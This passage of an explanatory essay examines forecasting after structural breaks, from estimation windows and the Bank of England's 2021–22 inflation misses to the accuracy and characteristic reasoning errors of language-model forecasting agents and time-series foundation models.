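At the threshold, where the long and short windows do equally badly, averaging them cuts the error almost in half. The average gives each new month 12 times the weight of an old one, which is the best weighting for a shift of that size. This fits a more general result by Pesaran, Pick and Pranovich, reported in *High-dimensional forecasting with known knowns and known unknowns* (2024). When a process has switched between two regimes, the best weights are constant within each regime but differ between them.

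Exponential smoothing has a large practical advantage, because it doesn't require knowing when the shift happened. But the table shows its performance at a favorable time, since one month after the shift, a forecast with the same weights would still miss 70% of the change.

Real series rarely have one clean break, so the best window has to be found by trial. *Forecasting under Long Memory and Nonstationarity* (2019) tested windows of 60 to 360 months on monthly inflation. Accuracy improved strongly as the window grew from 60 to 120 months, and windows of 120 to 240 months worked well. Software can also choose the window from the data. In simulations for *Rolling Window Selection in FAR Models with Structural Instabilities* (2026), this reduced relative forecast error by at least 0.28 compared with using the full sample when the process had changed, and lost little accuracy when it had not.

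Using a short window of recent data helps protect a forecast against a lasting change, but it also discards the record of rare disasters. Many analysts in finance use the last 60 or 120 months. Before the 2008 financial crisis, those months were unusually calm, so the estimates left out earlier turbulence and understated the uncertainty.

Michael Clements, David Hendry, Jennifer Castle and others have developed forecasting methods that recover quickly after a shift. A model that always predicts a return to the old average keeps missing in the same direction after that average changes. A forecast that next month will equal this month makes one large error and then recovers. But it also copies each month's noise, so in a stable series like the one above, its squared error is about twice that of a long average.

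A more common remedy is an *intercept correction*, which adds the model's latest error to its next forecast. Suppose a model always predicts inflation of 2%, but inflation goes from 2% to 4%, 6% and 8%. After seeing 4%, the forecaster adds 2 points and predicts 4% for the next period, but inflation rises to 6%. Each corrected forecast just repeats the latest inflation rate, so it is 2 points too low throughout the rise. Castle, Doornik and Hendry (2025), in *How the Bank of England could have avoided mis-forecasting UK inflation*, recommend replacing such corrections with a *broken trend*, a new slope fitted to the recent rise. After 4% and 6%, it gives 8%, which is correct.

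But if inflation then stays at 8%, the trend forecast for the next period is 10%. Hendry acknowledges the problem in INET Oxford's *Bank of England mis-forecasts spur development of new methods*: "A trend is your friend till it doth bend." Castle adds that the method's forecasts are very accurate except immediately after each new shift.

### A controlled test of one shift

The damage a break does to forecasts is hard to measure in real data, because nobody can observe the same series without the break. Sprangers, Challu and colleagues (2026), in *SynForecast*, solved this by generating artificial series in pairs. The two series in each pair had 144 monthly observations and were identical until one made a single jump of three times the typical standard deviation. The researchers made 300 pairs at a time, repeated the experiment five times, and forecast the last 18 months of every series.

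The test covered three methods. Seasonal Naive repeats the value from the same month a year earlier. AutoETS fits a form of exponential smoothing to the whole history. NHITS is a small neural network that, in this test, used only the latest 18 months. Each error in the table is the method's error without a jump plus the increase caused by the jump. An error of 1 means the forecasts missed by about as much as repeating last year's value did in the earlier data.

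| When the jump occurs | Seasonal Naive | AutoETS | NHITS |
|---|---|---|---|
| No jump | 1.01 | 0.81 | 0.72 |
| 72 months before the forecast | 1.01 | 0.88 | 0.72 |
| 36 months before | 1.01 | 0.88 | 0.73 |
| 18 months before | 1.01 | 0.89 | 1.05 |
| 6 months before | 2.15 | 0.96 | 2.11 |
| 1 month before | 2.63 | 2.25 | 2.62 |
| 6 months into the forecast | 2.15 | 2.09 | 2.05 |

NHITS is the most accurate of the three methods when nothing has changed, so an organization choosing by past accuracy would pick it. None of the three can predict a jump, and all are very inaccurate one month after it. Six months after a jump, the error of NHITS is more than twice that of AutoETS.

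The failures follow from how each method uses past data. When the jump came six months before the forecast, Seasonal Naive copied pre-jump values for 12 of the 18 months ahead. When the jump came six months into the forecast, its predictions were again at the wrong level for 12 months, and the average loss of accuracy was the same. AutoETS adapted within half a year, but its forecasts were still slightly less accurate six years later because it fits the whole history.

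*Universal Time Series Foundation Models Rest on a Category Error* (2026) proposes judging forecasting systems mainly by *time-to-recovery*, the number of periods until the error returns to its level before the break. The idea is useful, but the SynForecast results show that it needs some tolerance. Under a strict definition, AutoETS would not have recovered after 72 months, while NHITS would have nearly recovered by month 36. Yet a manager who needs a forecast six months after a shock would be much better off with AutoETS.

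The test covers only clean jumps in artificial data, and the researchers work for Nixtla, which develops the software. They warn that their findings may not apply to much larger models.

### Pretrained forecasting models

Those larger models are *time-series foundation models*. Developers train each one on a huge and varied collection of series, such as electricity use, traffic and retail sales. A user can then supply the history of a new series and get a forecast without refitting the model, which researchers call *zero-shot* forecasting. This could help after a break because, even if a series has never shifted before, the training data may include similar series that have.

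Dudley, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Under Regime Change*, studied how small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, respond to a structural break. They trained the networks on artificial sequences of 30 points in which the rule linking inputs to outputs changed somewhere between the 10th and 20th points, then tested them on sequences where it changed at the 12th. Errors jumped at the change in every version, but fell faster when the input included its exact position. Networks without that information still performed almost as well as the best possible method, which considers every point where the change could have occurred and weights each by how well it fits the data.

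The networks without the date were also less accurate before the change, because their forecasts had to allow for a break that might already have happened. Organizations often know when a law or contract takes effect, so they can reduce this problem by supplying the date. Dudley and colleagues did this with a pretrained model, without retraining it, and improved its forecasts of infectious disease and of market volatility around Federal Reserve announcements.

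*Generalisation Bounds of Zero-Shot Economic Forecasting using Time Series Foundation Models* (Jetwiriyanon, Susnjak and Ranathunga, 2025) tests three pretrained models on New Zealand's economic growth from 1999 to 2024, a period that includes the pandemic. Overall, the models matched or beat conventional methods. Both lost accuracy during rapid shocks, but the pretrained models recovered faster.

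The results for financial data are less favorable. *Forecasting Realized Volatility with Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) compared 17 models' forecasts of the size of price swings in 50 assets, before and after 1 March 2020. The models' ranking stayed mostly the same. With one exception, the pretrained models that were less accurate over the whole period than Log-HAR, a simple regression on recent volatility, were also less accurate than it on each side of the break. More elaborate versions of that regression changed rank the most, and after March 2020 they were among the least accurate models for daily and weekly forecasts.

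*Chronos-2* (2026) reports that, in a test on German consumer prices from 2021 to 2025, a leading pretrained model did about as well as standard statistical methods when it used only the history of the series it was forecasting. Its accuracy improved significantly when it was also given related price series. According to BIS (2026), the Bank for International Settlements' BISTRO model correctly predicted that the inflation wave of 2021 would persist, while standard benchmarks projected a return to the mean.

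Such results may be too good, because a recently trained model may have learned from the events it is supposed to predict. *From Vector Autoregressions to AI-based Time Series Forecasting* (2026) raises concern about this leak in economic data, where the training set may have included very similar series. *MACROCAST* (Carriero, Pettenuzzo and Shekhar, 2026) points out a second leak. Statistical offices revise their figures for years, so a model trained on the final numbers has information that no forecaster had at the time. *MACROCAST* lists BISTRO and a test of Chronos-2 among the work that does not rule out both leaks. In that test, Chronos-2 had its largest advantage over a conventional model during crises, when having seen the outcome would also help most.

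Carriero and colleagues built a small model that avoids both problems. They trained it first on simulated series, then on further simulations based only on the figures available at each date. It beat a simple rule based on the latest value in about 80% of the combinations of series and forecast distance, and it matched or beat Chronos-2. The benefits of pretraining are therefore not all due to leaked answers. But these results cover the whole test period, so they don't show how well the model does just after a break.

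A model's average error can hide much larger errors during a structural break. In *Do Time Series Foundation Model Benchmarks Hide Regime-Dependent Failures?*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested three pretrained models on traffic speeds. The forecasts missed by about 3 miles per hour overall, but by up to 11 when traffic was switching between free flow and congestion. Intervals that should have contained the actual speed 90% of the time did so as little as 55% of the time during these transitions. A crude method that sampled from each sensor's past speeds gave more reliable intervals during transitions, although it was far less accurate overall.

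Traffic jams happen every day and the training data contain many of them, so they are not structural breaks. If pretrained models are overconfident during such familiar changes, their stated ranges deserve little trust during unfamiliar ones. *Time Series Forecasting Benchmarks Need Scenario-Grounded Stress Testing* (2026) argues that fifteen years of benchmarks have rewarded low average error, and calls for tests built around specific kinds of failure. An organization choosing a forecasting model can run such a test by adding an artificial jump to its past data and measuring how long the forecasts take to recover.

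### When a decision changes the pattern

Sometimes an organization causes the break itself by changing a policy. The *Lucas critique*, which the economist Robert Lucas made in 1976, is that relationships in past data may be a poor guide to the effects of a new policy, because people's behavior depends partly on the policy they expect. When the policy changes, their expectations change too, and the old relationship can disappear.

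The standard example is the link between inflation and unemployment. In many past periods, unemployment was low when inflation was high, partly because inflation surprised workers and companies. If a government relies on this pattern and accepts higher inflation to keep unemployment low permanently, workers and companies come to expect that inflation and build it into wages and prices. Unemployment then returns to its earlier level, while inflation stays high.

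A shop can make the same mistake. Suppose it holds two surprise sales a year, each of which raises that week's revenue by 30%. An advisor trained on those records might recommend a sale every month. Customers would soon learn to wait for the next sale, and each one would raise revenue by less. The correction to British transport budgets, described earlier, carries a similar risk.

Every observation comes from the old policy, so the shop has no data on the new one, whichever window it chooses. It could look for other shops that hold monthly sales, or try the policy in a few branches until customers adjust. A one-month trial would mostly measure the old surprise effect.

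The critique matters only as far as people notice a policy change and respond to it, so a change in policy is not always a reason to ignore the record. A third sale in the year would probably work much like the first two. As with the small shifts in the sales example, the old data may be slightly wrong and still give the best available forecast.

### Britain's inflation forecasts, 2021–22

Central banks face both problems, since the economy can change around them and their own interest rates affect it. In August 2021 the Bank of England forecast that inflation would peak at 4.0% at the end of the year and return towards its 2% target by the end of 2023. Inflation reached 10.8% in the last quarter of 2022, 8.2 percentage points above the forecast for that quarter. Economists and policymakers made these forecasts by combining conventional models with their own judgment, without AI advisors.

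The Bank of England's *Forecast Evaluation Report* (2026) estimates where the error came from. Unexpected energy prices account for about 4 points. The Bank had based its gas price assumptions on financial markets, and its assumed price for the third quarter of 2022 was 77% too low. Higher world export prices added nearly 1 point under the Bank's usual assumptions about how such prices reach British consumers, and about 2 more because companies passed on costs faster and more fully than in the past.

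Most of the 8.2 points therefore came from shocks that no choice of estimation window would have predicted, but the extra 2 points arose because the usual relationship between costs and prices failed. This division is uncertain because Bank staff estimated the energy effect with a model they had improved using what they learned from the episode. With the model available in 2021, an economist who knew the future price of gas might still have forecast too little inflation.

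Relying on precedent hurt the forecasts more after the peak. Energy prices fell back, but inflation kept exceeding the Bank's forecasts. On average, forecasts made from August 2021 onwards underestimated inflation two years ahead by nearly 2 percentage points and wage growth by nearly 3. The Bank attributes much of this to higher inflation feeding into wages and then back into prices, and says that past episodes were unlikely to be a good guide to the strength of that effect. Economics Observatory's *Why did the Bank of England need a review of its forecasting* suggests that the Bank put too much faith in "anchored expectations", the idea that people would keep expecting low inflation. Expectations may well have been anchored because inflation had been low for so long.

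In its defence, the Bank says other forecasters did no better. Its typical error in forecasting inflation one year ahead rose from 0.6 percentage points in 2015–19 to 3.7 in 2022–25, but other forecasts also got worse. Over 2015–25, one-year-ahead errors were 10–20% larger than the Bank's for two standard statistical models and about 10% larger for outside forecasters. Coroneo (2025), in *Forecasting for monetary policy*, also found that the Bank's inflation forecasts were significantly more accurate than common statistical benchmarks, despite their large errors.

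This is good evidence that the Bank was not unusually incompetent, but weaker evidence that nobody could have done better, since the rival methods relied on much the same past. The two statistical models used data from 1997 onward, and the Bank's main economic model used data from 1987 onward. Inflation was low for most of those years, so beating the rival methods is little evidence of how well a forecaster handles the end of a calm period.

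Castle, Doornik and Hendry (2026), in *Could the Bank of England have avoided mis-forecasting UK inflation during 2021–24?*, argue that a different method would have done substantially better. As inflation rose, forecasts one step ahead kept missing in the same direction by growing amounts, and those errors contained enough information to fit a new trend and update the forecast. The argument is plausible for the period when inflation was rising and the Bank was slow to react. But Castle and colleagues made this comparison after the event, and a trend that forecast the rise well could have overshot when inflation peaked.

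There is evidence of that danger from the same period. Economics Observatory describes a model that captured the 2022 surge well but then predicted too much inflation for 2023. It assumed that 80% of the previous year's inflation would pass into labour costs, when the actual figure was 60%. The Bank also overreacted in one respect, within a year of expecting too little change. In August 2022 it assumed that gas prices would stay near their record high, and it forecast a prolonged fall in national output. Gas prices dropped quickly, and the prolonged fall in output did not happen.

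The Bank of England's governing body had Ben Bernanke, the former head of the US Federal Reserve, review its forecasting. *Ex-Fed chair Ben Bernanke finds 'significant shortcomings'* (Pylas, 2024) reports that the review criticized the Bank's methods but also found that accuracy had fallen by a similar amount at other major central banks. Its 12 recommendations included improving data and models, and helping staff learn from past errors and deal with structural change (Bank of England, 2024).

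Coroneo reports Bernanke's warning that when staff adjust a model's forecast by hand, they may hide the fact that the economy has changed and the model has not. Bernanke's review therefore advised the Bank to record every adjustment in detail, so that staff can later check which ones helped. It also advised replacing the Bank's fan charts, which show a range of outcomes around a central forecast, with alternative scenarios. Coroneo would keep probabilities alongside the scenarios, because whoever chooses which scenarios to publish may leave out an important risk. Hendry objects that the review said too little about how to forecast when breaks keep happening.

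The Bank has since revised several of its models, including how one represents the effect of interest rates. Between December 2021 and September 2023, the Bank raised its main rate by 5.15 points, although markets in August 2021 had expected a rise of only 0.45 points. The increases seem to have affected the economy sooner than past experience implied, so staff adjusted a model used for policy advice to make the effect arrive earlier. But the Bank thinks the savings households built up during the pandemic may have been one reason for the faster effect. If so, the adjustment may become out of date as those savings run down.

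## How language-model forecasters carry old patterns forward

When the Bank of England forecast inflation, its models projected past patterns forward and its staff judged which of those patterns still applied. A system built on a language model, which developers call an *agent* or *bot*, can now attempt both jobs. It searches for news, picks out earlier events that seem relevant and gives a probability. On the standard tests, the best of these systems are about as accurate as the best human forecasters, but their average scores are little guide to how well they forecast when a pattern breaks.

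### How accurate AI forecasters are

The forecasting website Metaculus regularly puts the same questions to bots and to a team of ten professional forecasters. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that in the summer of 2026 the professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, down from 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. The 2026 gap is far too small to rule out chance, but four of the ten professionals still outscored every individual bot. Most bots were also much weaker than the top ten, and a team of all 274 trailed the professionals by 12 points.

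In the Metaculus Cup, members of the public compete against bots. A bot called laertes had the highest score in the summer 2026 edition, according to standings published by FutureSearch, a company that sells AI forecasts. In July, forecasters on Metaculus had put the chance of a bot winning at 15%, as Astral Codex Ten reported.

ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters. Half of the overall score comes from questions based on data series such as share prices, and half from questions on prediction markets and forecasting sites, which more often concern one-off events. In July 2026 the institute reported that a system from Cassi AI had become the first named system to rank above the superforecasters' median on the market questions. But the superforecasters made their forecasts in 2024 on a different set of questions, so the comparison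 relies on a statistical adjustment. The superforecasters' market score is also based on only 57 resolved questions, compared with 521 for the data series, according to *The copier line*, an analysis of the benchmark's published data.

Good Judgment, a company that sells forecasts by human superforecasters, argues that AI systems are unusually well suited to data-rich questions with short deadlines. Its article *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* quotes its chief executive, Warren Hatch, as saying that when data are sparse and conditions are changing, "machines are backward looking by definition". Taken literally, that description also fits people, who have only the past to learn from. The article's better point is that some language models simply repeated the market prices included in their prompts. A good score on an unusual event may therefore reflect traders' judgment that the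 event would differ from past ones, and an organization whose question has no market can't draw on that judgment.

In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) accepts that AI now equals or beats top human forecasters on traditional questions, and says the next task is to learn how its performance declines on other kinds of questions.

### Two errors that need opposite corrections

A forecaster can follow the past too closely in two ways. Suppose a museum had about 1,000 visitors a week for ten years, and then 1,200, 1,400 and 1,600 in the last three weeks. One forecaster stays close to the ten-year average and predicts 1,100 for next week. Another extends the recent rise and predicts 1,800. The first forecast is probably too low if a new railway station has opened next door, and the second is too high if the rise came from a popular exhibition that closes on Sunday.

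Both forecasters carry an old pattern forward, but advising them to expect more change would improve the forecast of 1,100 and make the forecast of 1,800 worse. An organization that knows its AI advisor relies too much on the past therefore also needs to know which part of the past it relies on.

### A review of failed forecasts

FutureSearch has looked for such errors by *pastcasting*, or testing a forecaster on resolved questions while showing it only information from before the outcome. *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents* (Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of 1,417 such questions called Bench to the Future 2 (BTF-2). The questions date from October 2025, were resolved by the end of that year, and mostly concern policy, markets, diplomacy and court cases. FutureSearch saved about 10,000 web pages for each question, and the agents could search only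 those pages.

The researchers used models whose training data ended before October 2025. This precaution matters because Claude Opus 4.7, which has a later cutoff, seemed to draw on knowledge from after the questions were written.

Of the four leading models tested, Claude Opus 4.6 had the best Brier score, 0.131. FutureSearch's own system, which combines several runs and corrects for known biases, scored 0.119 on nearly the same questions. Grok 4.20 had the worst score, 0.165, but the best calibration. Liptay and colleagues compare Grok to a meteorologist who forecasts London's average chance of rain every day without looking at the radar. An organization that checked only calibration might choose an advisor that does little more than repeat base rates.

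Expert human forecasters then reviewed 130 of the Opus agent's forecasts. These were roughly the worst 5% by score, plus roughly the 5% that fell furthest behind FutureSearch's own system. Including the second group helped limit hindsight bias, because FutureSearch's system had not seen the outcomes either. The experts still judged most of the 130 forecasts to be of high quality. They found significant reasoning errors in 24, counting only errors the agent repeated in a second run.

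One type of error was applying a base rate too strictly after something had disrupted the process behind it. The experts also found that the agent sometimes assessed only the most extreme version of an event, or reached a good forecast and then retreated to a more conservative one. In other cases it misjudged whether leaders would do what they had said, or misunderstood their incentives. The paper gives no count for each type, so it is unclear how many of the 24 errors came from applying base rates too strictly.

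The 24 errors amount to less than 2% of the forecasts, but the experts did not examine the other 1,287, some of which may have been right for bad reasons. FutureSearch also has a commercial interest, since it sells forecasts and its own system performed best. Liptay and colleagues acknowledge that this system may be fitted too closely to these questions. FutureSearch selected the failures described below, so they show how an agent can go wrong but not how often.

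### Patterns that had lost their cause

In 2025 the Council of the European Union amended its nuclear sanctions on Iran in February, April, July and September. In two runs, the Opus agent put the chance of another amendment between 15 October and 31 December at 95%. The next amendment came in March 2026. FutureSearch's *History doesn't repeat itself as often as LLMs think* explains that the year's amendments had been leading up to a deadline in mid-October. The September package was a comprehensive overhaul timed to meet that deadline, and afterwards the Council had no pressing reason to act again.

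The agent's written reasoning suggests that its failed 95% forecast was not just bad luck. The agent had found the package and the deadline, and it noted that such a comprehensive package might reduce the need for further action. It then dismissed this possibility because a pause of several months "contradicts established patterns".

Even on its own, the record of amendments did not clearly support 95%. If their timing had been random, four in nine months would imply about a 68% chance of another within the question's eleven weeks. To reach 95%, the agent had to assume the amendments followed a regular schedule, and four dates are very little evidence of that. Knowing the reasons for their timing would have been more useful than a longer list of dates.

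The agent made the other error, assuming a recent trend would continue, in its forecast for the Argentine peso. The question was whether the peso would lose at least 8% of its official value between 15 October and the end of 2025. It had already lost 6.5% in five days, and the agent put the probability at 85%. The agent mentioned in its notes that the president's party was leading in a midterm election six days away. A win would normally strengthen the currency. The party won, the peso rose about 10% the next day, and by the end of the year it was down only about 5%. The agent should have given more weight to longer-term patterns, because a few days of panic before an election are a poor guide to the following two months.

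The agent relied too heavily on past elections when it forecast turnout for New York's 2025 mayoral election. It gave a 25% chance that voters would cast at least 1.3 million ballots, because no mayoral election had reached that number since 2001. About 2.2 million people voted. Laplace's rule, applied to the five elections between 2001 and 2025, gives 1/7, or 14%, so the agent had adjusted upward from the historical rate, but not nearly enough. Those earlier elections were uncompetitive, while in 2025 an independent candidate was courting voters whom the party primaries exclude, and turnout in the primary had already matched that of recent general elections.

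The lower house of Brazil's Congress had repeatedly scheduled a vote on a circular-economy bill, which covered recycling and waste, without ever holding it. The agent gave a 30% chance that the house would pass the bill by the end of the year in its first run, and 35% in its second. The house passed it on 29 October, twelve days before Brazil opened COP30, the United Nations climate summit. Hosting the summit gave the government a strong reason to want a new environmental law to show. In the first run, the agent made 17 searches about bill numbers and procedure and none about the summit. In the second, it found the summit but still gave more weight to the record of delays. FutureSearch's own system gave 70% and cited the summit as a strong political catalyst.

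Liptay and colleagues classify the Brazilian case as one of misunderstood incentives instead of over-strict base rates, but the two overlap. Incentives are part of the process that generates outcomes, so a forecaster who doesn't notice that an incentive has changed has no reason to discount the record of past outcomes.

A forecast can also improve by using precedents that fit the stage a situation has reached. In October 2025 Nigerian university lecturers were on a two-week warning strike, and their union's president said the next phase would be total. The agent gave a 72% chance of a new national strike of at least a week, partly because such warnings had usually led to longer strikes. FutureSearch's system gave 30%, based partly on the union's usual practice of allowing the government several weeks' grace after suspending a warning strike, and on universities closing for Christmas. No new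 strike took place.

### Judging only the extreme version of an event

On 15 October 2025 the Opus agent estimated a 15% chance that the United States would launch a drone strike or airstrike inside Venezuela by year's end. Its reasons included Russian-supplied air defences, opposition in Congress, and a troop presence too small for an invasion. FutureSearch's *Agents sometimes catastrophize* observes that most of these were reasons to doubt a major attack. On 24 December the CIA hit an empty dock with a drone, which was enough to make the answer yes. The outcome was still surprising, and FutureSearch warns about hindsight. The agent had considered a covert CIA operation but thought it would not involve a drone strike or airstrike.

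This is a reference class problem. Large attacks on another country are rare, and the obstacles to them are well documented. A single drone strike on an undefended target belongs to a different class, with fewer obstacles and probably a higher base rate. A question about "at least one strike" counts both, so the probability of a yes is at least as high as the probability of a single drone strike.

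This error can lead a forecaster to overlook a useful precedent. The agent gave a 7% chance that international inspectors would visit an Iranian nuclear facility other than the Bushehr power plant in the last quarter of 2025. It focused on the diplomatic dispute over the enrichment sites that had been bombed in June. But inspectors had been visiting undamaged facilities since late August, and by mid-November they had made seven inspections at four of them. If the agent had given more weight to the base rate of recent visits to those facilities, its forecast would have been much higher.

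### Fast growth and more capable models

Better models do not always outgrow such mistakes. Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, tested 29 language models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to Claude Opus 4.6, on forecasting quantities that grow faster and faster and may then reverse. By one measure, the more capable models made worse forecasts.

That measure is the *continuous ranked probability score*, or CRPS, which extends the Brier score from yes-or-no questions to numbers. Let *F*(*z*) be the probability a forecaster gives to the outcome being *z* or less, and let *y* be the actual outcome. The score is

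CRPS = ∫ (*F*(*z*) − 1[*z* ≥ *y*])² d*z*

where 1[*z* ≥ *y*] equals 1 if *z* is at least *y* and 0 otherwise. In other words, it calculates a Brier score for every possible threshold and adds them all up. Lower is better. If the forecast is a single number, the CRPS is simply the size of the miss.

Suppose two forecasters predict next month's cases of a disease, and there turn out to be 100. The table compares their scores. The Brier score is for the question "Will there be more than 500 cases?"

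| Forecast | Brier score | CRPS |
|---|---|---|
| 50% chance of 100 cases, 50% chance of 1,000 | 0.25 | 225 |
| 70% chance of 100 cases, 30% chance of 10,000 | 0.09 | 891 |

The second forecaster answers the yes-or-no question better but has a CRPS about four times as high, because CRPS penalizes how far above 500 the wrong figure was and the Brier score does not.

In the main experiment, Merrill and colleagues simulated 50 epidemics in which infections grew exponentially until a public-health measure slowed them. The models saw 60 days of rising, unlabeled numbers and forecast up to 210 days ahead. More capable models tended to be less accurate. The rank correlation (ρ) between general capability and accuracy was −0.62, on a scale from −1 (more capable models are always less accurate) to 1 (they are always more accurate).

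To check whether the reversal alone was responsible, they repeated the test with series that grew in a straight line before a similar drop. The correlation was +0.61, meaning that more capable models did better. In one appendix they describe this result as null, which conflicts with the reported correlation, but another test in which steady growth ended in a permanent drop gave +0.70. The problem therefore seems to require both fast growth and a reversal.

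The same thing happened in *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026), which adapts a strategy game to test forecasters. A model reads a report on several competing civilizations at turn 60 and predicts, for example, how much money one of them will have later. The game then continues to produce the actual result, which no model can have seen in training. More capable models forecast better 30 turns ahead (a correlation of +0.67 between capability and performance) but worse 210 turns ahead (−0.42).

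Merrill and colleagues also found negative correlations in real data on Covid cases (−0.54), American house prices before the 2008 crash (−0.67) and twelve episodes of hyperinflation (−0.59). They chose these cases because the growth had ended, so the results don't show how often such failures happen in practice. Measles gives a fairer test because the researchers used 1,339 seasonal outbreaks in American states between 1928 and 1962 without selecting for severity. The correlation was +0.64 two weeks ahead and −0.42 at sixteen weeks. But this result is fragile. Removing three models from the company Mistral weakened a sixteen-week correlation from −0.40 to −0.20, which could easily be chance. Influenza, which rises less steeply, showed no such effect.

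The errors came from the upper end of the forecasts. Each model gave a range, including a number it gave the outcome a 90% chance of staying below. More capable models set this number higher, while the bottom of the range hardly changed. When growth stopped, this number was sometimes too high by an enormous factor.

The more capable models gave wider ranges, so calling this overconfidence would be misleading. In the measles test, the limits meant to exceed 90% of outcomes were usually too low. Averaged across models, only 21% of outcomes sixteen weeks ahead fell below them. The more capable models came closer to 90%, but they did worse on CRPS because their occasional overshoots were so large.

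The ranking reverses under Brier scoring. The researchers converted the same numerical forecasts from the strategy game into probabilities that the outcome would exceed a threshold. For quantities that often fall, the correlation with capability was +0.50 under the Brier score and −0.51 under CRPS. An organization should choose the score that matches its decision. A hospital deciding whether to open one extra ward needs the chance of exceeding its capacity, and the more capable model may well be the better choice. A health service that orders supplies in proportion to the top of the forecast range could waste a lot of money if a single forecast is far too high.

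### A precedent the models neglected

The end of rapid growth is one of the best-established precedents, so this was not a failure to foresee something unprecedented. Epidemics run out of people to infect, and governments eventually stop hyperinflation. Cases that double every week for 210 days increase about a billionfold, but the largest population in the simulations was one million. The models extrapolated from the last 60 days and did not account for the many earlier episodes in which similar growth had ended. A forecaster who took the outside view would have asked how long such episodes usually last.

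The models had only unlabelled numbers to work from, so Merrill and colleagues tried adding a general warning that the current trend might not continue. The correlation stayed at about −0.60 for Covid and −0.50 for hyperinflation, but for house prices it weakened to −0.26 and was no longer statistically significant.

Saying what the numbers represented helped more, though unevenly. When the prompt named the country and the start date, the Covid correlation changed from −0.49 to +0.39, though some of that improvement may come from memorized data about what happened next. For measles, one sentence identifying the series as a communicable disease weakened the negative correlation at twenty weeks ahead from −0.50 to −0.08. For hyperinflation, naming the country and period made no difference.

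When the researchers asked four of the models directly what had been happening in each country, the models identified the hyperinflation in 46 of 48 answers. Yet in one forecast for Brazil in the 1980s, Claude Opus 4.6 mentioned the decisive factor and then set it aside, as in the sanctions case. It wrote that a currency reform could stabilize prices, then added "But following the trend" and gave central estimates about seven million times too high.

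Most of these tests used the models' lowest reasoning setting, but that does not seem to explain the result. The correlation in the strategy game was stronger among models that reasoned at length, and extra reasoning barely changed the long-range measles forecasts of three leading models.

Claude Opus 4.6 was the newest model in the study. FutureSearch has since tested newer ones on BTF-3, which has 2,386 questions, 371 of them numerical. Claude Opus 5 was the most accurate single model on both the yes-or-no and the numerical questions, so greater capability still helps on ordinary numerical forecasts. But the published scores don't separate fast-growing quantities from others, and the numerical score is normalized, which makes a few huge overshoots less visible. The scores therefore don't show whether newer models still make the same mistake.

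### Where the errors might come from

Language models plausibly learn to continue trends from their training data. They are trained to predict what comes next in existing text, and in most text a rising series of numbers goes on rising for a while. Merrill and colleagues did not test different training data, but they did test model size and *post-training*, the later stage of training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. They compared two sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1, with 70 billion and 405 billion parameters, before and after post-training. The table gives the average CRPS 210 days ahead, excluding the most extreme results.

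| Llama 3.1 model | Simulated epidemics | Steady growth without a drop |
|---|---|---|
| 70 billion, before post-training | 3,100 | 6.0 |
| 70 billion, after | 1.1 million | 7.3 |
| 405 billion, before | 67,000 | 5.8 |
| 405 billion, after | 36 quadrillion | 5.8 |

Larger size and post-training each made the epidemic forecasts worse, and together they made them wildly inaccurate. Post-training increased the error at least tenfold in 63% of the epidemics for the larger model, compared with 41% for the smaller one. But post-training can't be the only cause, because even before it, the larger model's average error was about 22 times the smaller model's.

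This experiment doesn't closely resemble ordinary use. The researchers gave the models a bare list of numbers to continue, without instructions, because raw models don't reliably follow them. An assistant trained for conversation may be unusually bad at that task. Meta's post-training also combines several methods, so the experiment cannot show which of them made performance worse.

Scoring rules could reinforce both errors. The Brier penalty on a single question can never exceed 1, so training only on yes-or-no questions does little to teach a model to distinguish 10,000 cases from 10 billion. Merrill and colleagues argue that such training would leave the overshooting in place, though they did not test this. Average scores also give little reward for noticing when a base rate has stopped applying. In the earlier example of 100 cases, recognizing every novel one improved the score only from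 0.072 to 0.057, a difference that a developer could easily miss or accept.

Some bots also have explicit instructions to favour the status quo. Wilson published the control prompt that Metaculus used in an experiment on prompts. It requires the model to state what would happen if nothing changed and to describe how each answer could come about. It also includes a reminder that good forecasters "put extra weight on the status quo outcome" because the world usually changes slowly.

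This is good advice on average, and it can't explain the BTF-2 failures, because the Opus agent in that review had no forecasting guidance. A longer prompt with forecasting tips left its score unchanged at 0.131. Wilson's results don't show whether the sentence about the status quo helps or harms, because the other prompts differed from the control prompt in many ways. They scored better than the control with some models and worse with others.

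The instruction is also ambiguous, because "nothing changes" can mean that a situation stays as it is or that a pattern continues. In the sanctions case, the agent could have taken it to mean "no new amendment" or "another amendment every few months". The next table uses the simpler meaning, in which the event in question doesn't happen.

| Event | Agent's forecast | Status quo answer | Outcome |
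|---|---|---|---|
| EU amends its nuclear sanctions on Iran | 95% | No | No |
| Peso loses at least 8% | 85% | No | No |
| Brazil's lower house passes the bill | 30% | No | Yes |
| New York turnout reaches 1.3 million | 25% | No | Yes |
| United States strikes Venezuela | 15% | No | Yes |

Giving more weight to the status quo would have improved two of these forecasts and worsened three, so one general instruction cannot correct all of them. Because these failures were selected, the proportions don't show how common each kind of error is.

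### Evidence that base rates help, and a different list of errors

Other evidence suggests that many bots would benefit from more careful use of precedent. Metaculus surveyed 39 people who had built bots for its autumn 2025 tournament. It found that 40% of the top 15 winners said their bots calculated base rates explicitly and rigorously, compared with 7% of the bottom half. Among winners, 34% looked up similar questions that had already been resolved, while none of the other respondents did. The sample is small, and builders who take care over base rates probably take care over other things too. Still, the pattern is hard to reconcile with the idea that base rates generally harm AI forecasters.

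BTF-2 offers similar evidence. Liptay and colleagues used a language model to rank the considerations in each written forecast. Comparison with similar cases was among the three most prominent considerations in 39% of forecasts by FutureSearch's own system, 34% of those by the Opus agent and 24% of those by GPT-5.4. FutureSearch's system, the most accurate, used precedent at least as much as the others. It differed from them far more in how often it considered why its forecast might be wrong, a technique covered later among the remedies. The ranking is subjective, and it may have been influenced by the fixed structure that FutureSearch's system followed in its forecasts.

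In *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, Wang, Wang and Deng (2026) introduced FABENCH, a set of 287 questions posed as of 1 July 2026. They tested agents built on eight models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, with and without access to earlier news and web pages. With that access, the leading agents were about as accurate as the betting market Polymarket on the 54 questions that allowed a comparison. But on 76 of the 287 questions, the agents did worse on average than a constant forecast of 50%, whether or not they could search.

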